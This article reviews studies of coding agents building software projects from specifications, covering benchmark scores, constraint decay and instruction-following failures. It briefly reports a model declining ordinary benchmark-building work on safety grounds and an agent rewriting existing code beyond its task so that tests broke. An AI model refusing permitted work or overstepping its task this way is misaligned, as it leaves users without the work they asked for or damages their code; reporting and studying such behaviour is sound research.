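In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents an empty directory and a single document and asked for a complete, installable Python library. Each of the 104 tasks is based on a real library. The documents average about 18,800 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and list the expected directory layout and every function and class. After the agent stops, the benchmark runs the original library's tests on the result. The main score is the average share of tests passed.

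Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code had the best result in December 2025, at 40.2%. It passed 51.8% of the tests for libraries of up to 1,500 lines but only 25.1% for those of 4,000 lines or more. No model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries.

Many projects were incomplete because the agent stopped too soon. Ding and colleagues count a run as an early stop if the agent declares the task finished in fewer than 100 turns, and as a non-finish if it never declares it finished, usually because it is waiting for a reply or has run out of time. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% of tasks and never finished in another 46.2%. GPT-5 never finished in 84.5%. It tended to pause partway and ask for permission with messages such as "I have set up the structure, should I proceed?" Nobody was there to answer, so the project could be left with nearly empty directories. Claude Sonnet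 4 never stopped early and failed to finish in only 1.9% of tasks.

Stopping before 100 turns is a crude sign of missing work, especially for newer models. When *E2E-SWE* (2026) reran the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 averaged 53 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 82, yet these two had the highest scores of the models reported. The rule would count many of their runs as early stops. Cutting an agent off does still lower its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose steadily as Ding and colleagues raised the turn limit from 50 to 200, and hardly changed after that.

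Other failures were directly structural. Agents sometimes omitted `__init__.py`, the file that marks a directory as a Python package, or mishandled imports between their own files. The tests then failed with import errors even when the logic in the files was correct. Ding and colleagues call import errors a significant portion of the failures but give no percentage. They also observed that agents lost track of the overall architecture over hundreds of steps, so later files no longer fit with earlier ones.

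Scores have risen quickly since then. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), from November, lists these results:

| Model | Score on NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% |

*E2E-SWE* reports much lower figures for two of the same models, 22.1% for Claude Opus 5 (23 of 104 libraries) and 7.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol (8 of 104). Most of the difference comes from how the two papers score results. *E2E-SWE* uses pass@1, which counts a library only if it passes every test, while the November scores appear to be the usual average share of tests passed. An agent can apparently pass three-quarters of the tests on average and still complete fewer than a quarter of the projects. The setups also differed, since *E2E-SWE* switched off network access and installed the required packages in advance.

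The benchmark itself may cause some of those failures. *E2E-SWE* notes that the libraries in NL2Repo-Bench are smaller than those in its own benchmark, and concludes that something besides difficulty keeps the scores low. The tests are one possible cause, since the original developers wrote them for their own code. Ding and colleagues checked that each document covers the functions the tests use, but they still list mismatches with what the tests require as a common type of failure.

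### Results on the newest agents

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tests more recent models on 17 tasks in six programming languages. The agent receives a product description, a list of the names and commands through which people will use the product, and an empty directory. It has two hours to build the project, and it succeeds only if the project passes every hidden test.

GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness completed 15 of the 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in the OpenCode harness but only 11 in Claude Code. The two weakest of the 18 combinations of model and harness completed one task each. Each combination had one attempt per task, so some of these differences are luck. Yang and colleagues left out Claude Fable 5.1 because it sometimes declined to continue on safety grounds while they were building the tasks.

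Across all the combinations, 172 of 306 runs failed, for quite different reasons.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Submitted, but failed at least one test | 121 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without the submission file | 19 |
| Reached a token limit while reasoning | 3 |
| Hidden tests interrupted | 1 |

Of the 121 projects that failed a test, 95 passed at least 90% of their hidden tests and 23 passed at least 99%. The top combination's two failed projects passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. The failures are mostly small errors in behaviour, and few of the projects can have been missing a large part.

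The 19 runs without a submission file are closer to missing structure. To submit, the agent had to create a file at an exact path containing one exact line. The instructions explained this and warned that the attempt would fail without the file. In effect, every agent received the same structural constraint in the same words, and about 6% of runs ended without meeting it. All 19 came from four models: Step 5 Preview (8), Seed 2.1 Turbo (6), Hy4 Preview (4) and Qwen3.8 Max (1). The agent submitted in all 136 runs with OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some of the 19 agents may have given up on the task instead of forgetting the file, so agents overlooked it in at most about 6% of runs.

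### What the tests don't check

A high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that an agent delivers the structure someone asked for. Yang and colleagues deliberately let the agent decide how to organise the code. They rewrote the original projects' tests so that none depends on how the source files are arranged, and their reviewers checked for accidental structural requirements. An agent could put an entire Python library in one file and still pass, and the faulty bookmark service would pass tests like these too.

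Zero2Repo tests whether the delivered project is complete enough to run. The judge copies the directory into a fresh environment, adds the tests and runs them, without installing, building or repairing anything. If the agent did not build a program that the tests need, the task fails.

NL2Repo-Bench's documents request a directory layout, but only the tests affect the score. The tests import code from particular paths, so a library fails some of them if a module they import is missing or has the wrong name. *From Repositories to Training Environments* mentions this as a way for working code to fail. A directory that no test imports from can be missing without affecting the score. A missing module causes only the tests that depend on it to fail, because Ding and colleagues changed the test runner to continue after import errors.

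The benchmark can also hide missing files. Yang and colleagues point out that it restores the original library's packaging files, which tell Python how to install the library and what else it needs, before running the tests. An agent that never wrote these files could therefore still score well, although the task asks for an installable library. Ding and colleagues also removed checks for files such as the README and the licence, or created dummy versions in advance. This makes sense because they wanted to measure whether the code works, but it means the scores can't be used to tell how often agents omit these files.

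In a newer benchmark, *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use 150 tasks based on much larger libraries, with a median of 74,000 lines. They argue that the share of tests passed can overstate how much of a project works, while a single verdict on the whole project hides whatever does work. Their documents therefore specify each feature separately and arrange the features in layers by dependency. These layers organize functionality but don't prescribe where the code must go.

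### Why the rates differ so much

Models are good at producing things that a request names, such as a class or a file at a given path, but worse at following rules about how parts relate, such as which layer may import which. RealBench shows this most clearly because the same models built the same projects. GPT-4o produced 88% of the named parts of projects with 500 to 1,000 lines in one reply and scored 3.48 out of 4 for architecture. On projects over 2,000 lines, it produced 92% of the parts but scored only 1.60. Success also tends to fall as one prompt adds more structural requirements, which Dente and colleagues call constraint decay.

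How recent the model is explains much of the rest. NL2Repo-Bench gives the fairest comparison over time because its tasks stayed the same. In under a year, the best average score rose from 40.2% to 75.3%, and the most libraries completed in a single run rose from 5 to 23. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, even a small model improved from 23.8% to 46.4% after its developers trained it on thousands of examples of building a project from scratch. The 38.2% for architecture rules comes from older agents. Today's agents would probably do better, but it's hard to say how much because the benchmarks with results for new models don't test architecture.

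Results also depend on whether anything checked the code while the agent was working. The models in RealBench couldn't run their code, while the agents in Zero2Repo could and were encouraged to write tests and fix what failed. To measure the effect of better checks, Ding and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the normally hidden tests. Its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries it completed rose from 3 to 18.

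In the instruction-file study, Voria and colleagues judged each commit separately, so an agent that added a feature in one commit and the required test in the next would have broken a testing rule in the first. The finished work might still have passed the same check. Running checks helps an agent follow the requested structure only if one of them covers the layout.

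## What happens when one prompt sets several structural requirements?

A program usually works less well when the prompt sets several structural requirements. Dente and colleagues presented the main study of this effect, *Constraint decay*, at the language-modelling conference COLM in October 2026. Capable agents' test scores fell by about 30 percentage points as the prompt went from no structural requirements to three. The agents still built most of the required structure, at least by a lenient measure. Most of the errors were in what the program did when it ran.

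### One service, ten versions of the prompt

In every task, the agent builds the server side of a blogging site called Conduit from scratch. Users of the site post articles, comment on them and follow each other. The prompt starts with about 500 lines in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing the requests a web service accepts and the replies it must send. This description is the same in every task, so agents at every level must meet the same behavioural requirements.

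The rest of the prompt names one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries that handle the routine parts of a web service. Flask, FastAPI, Django and aiohttp are for Python, and Express, Koa, Fastify and Hono are for JavaScript. The prompt then adds up to three structural requirements:

- **Layers.** The code must have the same four layers as the bookmark service, each in its own directory, and each layer may depend only on the one below it.
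- **A database.** This is either SQLite, which keeps the data in a single file, or PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server.
- **An object-relational mapper (ORM).** This is a library that lets code treat database rows as ordinary objects.

An ORM needs a database, which leaves ten valid combinations per framework and 80 tasks in all.

| Level | Structural requirements | Versions per framework |
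|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 1 |
| L1 | Layers, or a database | 3 |
| L2 | Layers and a database, or a database and an ORM | 4 |
| L3 | Layers, a database and an ORM | 2 |

L0 still has a few fixed requirements, including the framework, a list of dependencies and a script named `run.sh` that starts the server. But it doesn't specify how to store data, so an agent can keep it all in memory.

After the agent stops, the evaluation copies its changes into a fresh environment, starts the server and sends it 32 requests. The main score is the share of the 291 assertions that pass. The requests run in a fixed order and reuse earlier results, such as the login token, so one bug in the login code can make a large part of the suite fail. A loss of 30 points therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the service is broken.

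### Three lenient verifiers

Three verifiers check the structure by reading the lines the agent added. A project that fails any relevant verifier scores zero, however many assertions it passes.

The architecture verifier uses an alias table to match directory names to the four layers, so `handlers/` and `views/` both count as routes. At least three of the four layers must have their own directory. The verifier ranks the layers from models at the bottom to routes at the top, and reports any file that imports from a layer above its own. It allows all downward imports, so a route that imports directly from a repository passes, even though the prompt requires code to reach the repositories only through the services.

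The faulty bookmark service would almost certainly pass this check. It has directories for three layers, its forbidden import runs from a higher layer to a lower one, and the verifier doesn't test whether the methods in `services/` do anything.

The other two verifiers search the code for telltale text. The database verifier looks for signs of the required database, such as an import of its driver, and rejects the project if it also finds signs of the other database. A mention in the dependency list is enough to pass the ORM verifier, so an agent could list SQLAlchemy, the ORM that the Python prompts require, and still write all its database queries by hand.

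### How far the scores fell

Dente and colleagues tested seven models, some in both harnesses. The table leaves out Devstral-Small, which never passed more than 7% of the assertions.

| Model | Harness | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5* | OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5* | Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
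| Kimi-K2.5* | Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2* | Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mini-SWE-Agent | 29.6% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | OpenHands | 26.2% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

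\* Tested on 16 of the 80 tasks.

The first eight rows are the capable configurations, which passed more than half of the assertions at L0. Their average pass rate fell from 78.1% at L0 to 48.5% at L3. Complete successes, measured by pass@1, were much rarer. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands had the best L3 score, at 78.6%, but its pass@1 was 8.3%.

The fall wasn't always steady. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better at L1 than at L0 in both harnesses, and GPT-5.2 recovered 21 points between L2 and L3. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming an ORM helped GPT-5.2 by clarifying how the code should access the database. Chance could also explain much of it, because the starred models were tested on only four tasks at each level.

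The 16 tasks also seem to exaggerate the decline. Four of the capable configurations ran both sets, and their scores dropped by an average of 32 points on the full 80 tasks but 43 on the 16. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 might therefore have lost somewhat less on the full set.

To separate the requirements, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one of them.

| Added requirement | Average change in score (± standard error) |
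|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 ± 2.5 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 ± 2.5 points |
| Layers | −9.1 ± 1.6 points |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | −1.5 ± 2.1 points |
| Sequelize (ORM for JavaScript) | −0.6 ± 2.2 points |

The ORM effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Both tasks in each ORM pair require a database, so the figures measure only the effect of using an ORM instead of writing queries directly.

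The choice of framework mattered at least as much as the level. Averaged over all levels for three of the models, agents passed about 50% of assertions with Express, Koa and Flask, 38% with aiohttp, 32% with Fastify, about 25% with Django and FastAPI, and 18.5% with Hono. Dente and colleagues attribute the low scores for Django and FastAPI to behaviour these frameworks set up implicitly by convention. That explanation doesn't fit Hono, which is used much like Express. They suspect its low score comes from an extra setup step that may be rare in training data.

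From L0 to L3, the average run's input also rose from about 1.0 million to 3.1 million tokens, and its output doubled from about 13,000 to 26,000.

### The structure was mostly there

Scoring the same projects without the verifiers raised no configuration's score by more than 2.7 points at any level, and the average drop from L0 to L3 shrank only from 29.6 to 28.4 points. Scores would have risen sharply if agents had often ignored the requested structure. Among the runs with structural requirements that passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke one of those requirements.

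The causes of failure support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 sorted the failed runs of two models in Mini-SWE-Agent by cause, using the end of each session, the test results, the server logs and the verifiers' findings.

| Main cause of failure | Qwen3-Coder-Next | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Server ran but behaved wrongly | 137 | 20 |
| Server did not start | 24 | 6 |
| Implementation incomplete | 18 | 1 |
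| Reply in the wrong format | 7 | 1 |
| Agent stuck in a loop | 6 | 0 |
| Structural requirement broken | 2 | 0 |
| Total failed runs | 194 | 28 |

Of the 137 Qwen3-Coder-Next projects that ran but behaved wrongly, 64 had database problems. In 35 of these, the queries ran but returned the wrong data, and in the other 29 the database code crashed. Another 31 projects had faults in login or token checking. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's 20 cases failed because Fastify rejects certain requests with an empty body unless the programmer changes a default. One of the researchers labelled 50 of the Qwen3-Coder-Next cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2's labels on 49. That check covered only the reasons for wrong behaviour, not the main causes in the table.

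So agents mostly produced the structure that the verifiers check for, but how much of the requested structure they produced is less certain. Dente and colleagues argue that any violations their verifiers missed could only make the measured decline too small, because projects with missed violations kept scores they should have lost. This is a good defence of the decline, but the same missed violations inflate the adherence figures.

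The 0.7% also leaves out projects that failed the tests, and the table records only one main cause for each. A project with a broken login and a missing layer probably counts under wrong behaviour. A project without `run.sh` would probably count under servers that did not start, since none of the three verifiers checks for the mandatory files.

Stricter tests on other kinds of requirement find far more violations. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 303 repair tasks in Python projects, also using Mini-SWE-Agent. Each task came with one extra requirement adapted from a real code review. For example, one task required the code to raise an error for unsupported data types and name the type in the error message. Of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke the extra requirement. Every task has a reference solution that fixes the bug and meets the requirement,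 so the requirements weren't impossible.

These requirements concern details of behaviour more than layout, and He and colleagues removed any requirements about naming or formatting. The kind of requirement probably explains part of the gap between 34% and 0.7%. The checks may explain the rest, since a test that runs the code and looks for the right error message is much harder to pass by accident than a search for directory names.

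Other evidence does suggest that agents are good at putting files where the prompt says. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with several rounds of instructions, reports almost perfect compliance with isolated constraints such as file paths, but compliance falls sharply for constraints that need continuous planning or coordination across the project.

### Layers without a database

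The 30-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of a layout request, because a database requirement changes what the program has to do as well as how it is organised. The agent has to connect to the database, create tables and write queries, and an agent that keeps its data in memory can skip all of this. A fair test of a layout request would add only the layers.

The average of −9.1 points for layers comes close to measuring their effect alone, but about three-quarters of the pairs behind it already required a database. It also includes weak models whose scores were already too low to fall much. The 16-task set gives a cleaner comparison because its L1 tasks add only the layers. It covers the aiohttp, Express, FastAPI and Fastify frameworks.

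| Model | Harness | No structural requirements | Layers only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | +3.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | +1.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | −14.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 67.6% | 48.9% | −18.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 76.7% | 57.6% | −19.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 81.6% | 60.6% | −21.0 |
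| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 87.7% | 66.4% | −21.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | −28.9 |

On these tasks, asking for layers alone lowered scores by an average of 14.8 points, almost as much as the further 15.7 points that the same configurations lost when the prompt also required PostgreSQL. The effect is clearest for GPT-5.2. The verifiers took nothing off its L1 score, so its whole 28.9-point loss came from how the program behaved. However, each average rests on only four tasks, and MiniMax-M2.5 shows that the loss isn't inevitable.

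Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the extra work it creates. Four layers need more files and more connecting code than a single file does, so an agent that follows the layout has more places to make a mistake. The three models tested only on this set wrote 1.8 to 3.1 times as many tokens when the layers were added.

### Adding features to existing projects

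Agents usually work on projects that already have a structure, and the decline might occur only when they build from scratch. To test this, Dente and colleagues took five existing implementations of the same blogging service, all with layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM. They created 20 tasks by removing whole features, such as commenting. The missing code ranged from 161 to 2,604 lines across 2 to 46 files. The prompt gave the OpenAPI description and one sentence asking the agent to add the missing features.

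| Model | Pass@1, Mini-SWE-Agent | Pass@1, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 16.7% | 13.3% |

These tasks are hard for the models, but they provide little evidence about structural requirements. Dente and colleagues didn't test the same projects without the layers and the database, and they acknowledge that they can't isolate structure as the cause. They also didn't run the verifiers here, so an agent could have put all the comment code in one file and still passed. Because the prompt contained no layout instructions, a structural check would have measured conformance rather than adherence.

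### Newer models

The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Newer models can handle more requirements at once when writing ordinary text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts that met between one and 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter. GPT-5.2 met every constraint less than half the time once there were two, while GPT-5.5 didn't fall below half until there were seven. If the same holds for code, constraint decay should set in later for newer agents, though results from short texts are a poor guide to how much later.

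Extra requirements don't seem to reduce task completion on repair tasks. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues, adding constraints about which files to change, which tests to run and what to report. Across the 14 combinations of model and harness tested both with and without these constraints, task completion was an average of 0.7 percentage points higher with them. However, even the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met only 70.1% of the constraints, and it met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks.

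This is roughly the reverse of constraint decay, since the programs work but the agent breaks instructions. One likely reason is that most of the constraints in *ANCHOR* govern how the agent works, so they add much less to build than a database or a set of layers does. The process that generated them was also meant to discard any that would make the task infeasible. Zhu and colleagues also point out that an agent can complete a task while ignoring a constraint, so the completion rate may have stayed steady partly because the instructions the agent didn't follow added no difficulty.

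*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* includes a small comparison that comes closest to a layers-only test on a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task-management service three times from the functional requirements alone and three times from those requirements plus a written architecture. The architecture specified a file layout, separate services and an event bus, which passes messages between services so that they never call each other directly. All data stayed in memory, so no database complicated the comparison.

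There was no sign of decay. All six projects, three built with a written architecture and three without, had code to handle each of the 25 required web addresses, and the two groups used almost the same number of tokens. Three runs per group are too few to rule out a modest effect, though, and checking that a handler exists is a much weaker test than 291 assertions about replies. The automated check of the architecture was also lenient. It gave the projects without the written architecture a compliance score of 96.8%, even though none of them had an event bus and a model judge gave them 3.0 out of 10 for architectural adherence, against 7.7 for the others.

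## Why do models leave out what the prompt asked for?

No experiment has traced a missing directory to a single cause. Researchers have proposed at least six causes, with uneven support. The evidence is strongest for unwritten requirements and outdated instructions, because experimenters changed the instructions and the code changed with them. Experiments also show that models drop more instructions when a prompt contains more of them, though most of this evidence comes from ordinary prose. Explanations based on training are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them on project layout.

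### Layouts that models choose for themselves

When a prompt doesn't specify a layout, a model follows tendencies learned in training. If those tendencies favour one or two files, a model asked for five directories may revert to fewer files partway through.

The best evidence on these habits comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation*. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build 94 real command-line tools from descriptions. Each agent started with an empty directory in OpenHands or Mini-SWE-Agent and could organise the code however it liked. The tests compared only each generated tool's output and file changes with those of the original.

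Every model's median project had between one and three files, while the human-written originals varied much more. Hu and colleagues suggest that fewer files mean fewer broken imports and make it easier to keep the whole program within the model's context window. They didn't test this explanation.

The gap between people and models may also be smaller than it looks. Of the 94 original tools, 61 are small or medium, with at most about 4,000 lines. Hu and colleagues report averages of 1.62 files for the small tools and 2.33 for the medium ones. If those figures describe the originals, as they seem to, one to three files is normal for most of the tasks, and the contrast comes mainly from the 33 largest tools. The generated tools were also often incomplete, which would make them smaller. Even the best model matched the original's behaviour in only 43.8% of tests on average, and some runs produced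 no files.

Another habit is submitting the first draft without checking it, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did. In several Go projects, it never ran `go mod init`, which creates the file Go needs to build a project. Only 44.7% of its tools could be installed, compared with 93.1% for Kimi-K2.5, which usually ran many more checks before submitting.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts didn't specify a layout and so no model ignored one. When Dente and colleagues asked for layers, agents mostly created the directories, so models can follow an explicit request despite a preference for few files. That preference probably matters most for what the request doesn't specify.

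### Rewards that ignore layout

Developers train models to program partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is the share of tests passed, a one-file bookmark service scores the same as a layered one that passes the same tests. One-file versions might even score slightly higher on average, since each additional file is another chance for a broken import. Companies publish little about the rewards they use, so it isn't clear how well this describes current models.

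*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that have learned to follow some constraints can also follow unfamiliar ones. An older benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint on ordinary text, such as a maximum number of sentences, and many models scored above 80% on it. The paper's benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, each checked by a short Python program, attached to 300 prompts from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

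Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models had overfitted to the IFEval constraints. That's probably part of the explanation, but they also chose difficult constraints on purpose. One requires two statements for every question, which would be hard even for a model familiar with that constraint.

Their training experiments give clearer evidence. They rewarded a version of Tülu 3, a small open model, for each constraint that a checking program confirmed it had met. They trained it on the IFEval constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

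| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench (constraints not used in training) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of general replies) | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7% | 66.4% |

Training on checkable constraints clearly helped models follow new ones, but less than it helped with the constraints used in training. Adding more IFEval constraints to the training data raised the IFEval score but had much less effect on IFBench. Models also did worse when the range of numbers in a familiar constraint differed between training and testing (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test) than when the ranges matched.

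The fall in AlpacaEval 2 scores is the most relevant result here. The reward covered only the constraints, and general quality got worse. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two with a request for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. Models trained on constraints tended to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the recipe. A coding model rewarded only for passing tests could neglect project structure in the same way.

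These experiments show that rewards change what small models prioritise, but they don't show that test-based rewards cause models to leave out directories. None of IFBench's categories covers files or directories. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training two copies of a coding model, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and following the requested layout.

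### Many instructions at once

Each instruction in a prompt is one more thing for the model to track, and may interfere with the others. The largest early experiment on this, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

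Under this load, models mostly left words out instead of using them in the wrong form. Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it altered. Models were also more likely to miss words near the end of the list, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. Putting the most important requirements first might therefore help with a moderately long list, although Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that the advantage of being early in the list mostly disappeared above 300 words.

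That test is too easy for newer models. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated it in May 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newest models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% when given 5,000.

Other kinds of instruction are still much harder. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, forbidden words, exact opening lines and similar features. With 80 or more rules, no model ever satisfied all of them. Part of the difference comes from all-or-nothing scoring, under which scores fall quickly as rules are added. The rules also constrain one another. Including one more word in a report hardly affects the other words, whereas a word limit affects every sentence.

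*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) measured these interactions with prompts that combined up to 20 instructions, drawn at random from a pool of 22. The instructions covered matters such as format, length and required sections. The table gives the average share of instructions each model followed when answering requests for advice.

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
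| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

Some of this loss was unavoidable because Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove impossible combinations. An instruction to reply in JSON, a strict data format, is incompatible with nine of the others. In a prompt with 20 instructions, a model that replies in JSON must break about eight others. But models also failed on pairs they could have satisfied. One model never wrote exactly five bullet points and included a section on assumptions in the same reply. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that such pairs make up about 12% of the total, which is slightly above their own confidence interval (4.6% to 11.6%), so the true share may be lower.

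Adherence also declines in code as instructions are added, but less steeply for some models. When given 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of them on programming tasks, more than twice its share on advice tasks. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), found that adherence to particular instructions can drop sharply even in a short list. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20% of the time when there were five others.

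One mistake can also break several constraints at once. In Vasileva's example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

These are controlled experiments, so they show that adding instructions lowers adherence, at least for text. They explain little about a request as short as the bookmark example, whose eight constraints are compatible. The number of instructions is a better explanation when a long instruction file accompanies the prompt. According to *Catastrophic Remembering* (2026), an article about Chakrabarti's research on 1,867 public repositories, the median instruction file contains 39 instructions and one in ten contains at least 131.

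### Longer files and longer sessions

The length of an instruction file doesn't seem, by itself, to make models follow it less. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two web projects, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without that instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so its presence reliably shows that the agent followed the instruction.

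McMillan varied four features of the instruction files.

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule: five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

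None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. For length and contradiction, the analysis favours no effect by factors of about 10 and 20, respectively. It rules out only effects larger than about six percentage points for position and the number of files. Files much longer than 500 lines, or 500 lines of rules that interfere with one another, might still cause problems.

Adherence fell as a session produced more code, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, if the chance of a comment were 80% for one function, it would be about 69% ten functions later. The decline varied considerably across the five tasks.

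| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment | Change in odds per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check address | 1.0 | 82.6% | Too few functions |
| Build a button | 1.2 | 84.4% | Too few functions |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | None detected |
| Reorganise a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

In sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission was at the fourth function. After that, 55% of functions still had the comment, so the agent hadn't simply forgotten the rule. Compliance also depended on the kind of file. On the analytics task, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of a page) fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high in files that defined whole pages or their layout.

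McMillan noticed the decline over a session while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it. The agents also chose the order in which they wrote the functions, so later functions may have differed in ways that made the comment easier to omit. The evidence for the decline is therefore only suggestive, whereas the result on file length comes from a controlled comparison.

It would also affect some structural constraints more than others. An agent has to create `models/` only once, and can do so at the start. But it has to follow the import rule in every new route, so it has more chances to break the rule in a longer session.

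Long replies show a similar pattern. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the required parts of a 16,000-token text but only 66.2% when the target was 32,000 tokens. In another experiment, compliance with formatting rules fell from 81% to 64% over a 20-turn conversation. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points, so the models could often follow the rules but had trouble finding or using them after a long conversation. Those models are old, and an agent can also leave parts out because it stops early, as many did in NL2Repo-Bench.

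### Instructions that disagree with the code

An instruction file can also be wrong. When developers move or rewrite code without updating the file, the agent receives a description of the project that conflicts with the code. Treude and Baltes (2026) call this context rot in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. Their checker flagged possible outdated references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

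Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, for example, the file prescribed `print` for status messages, while the code used Python's logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, for 320 runs in total.

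In the half of the runs where agents received no guidance about the conflict between the outdated file and the code, 90.1% of their choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

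In the other half, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagreed and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and every run passed its tests.

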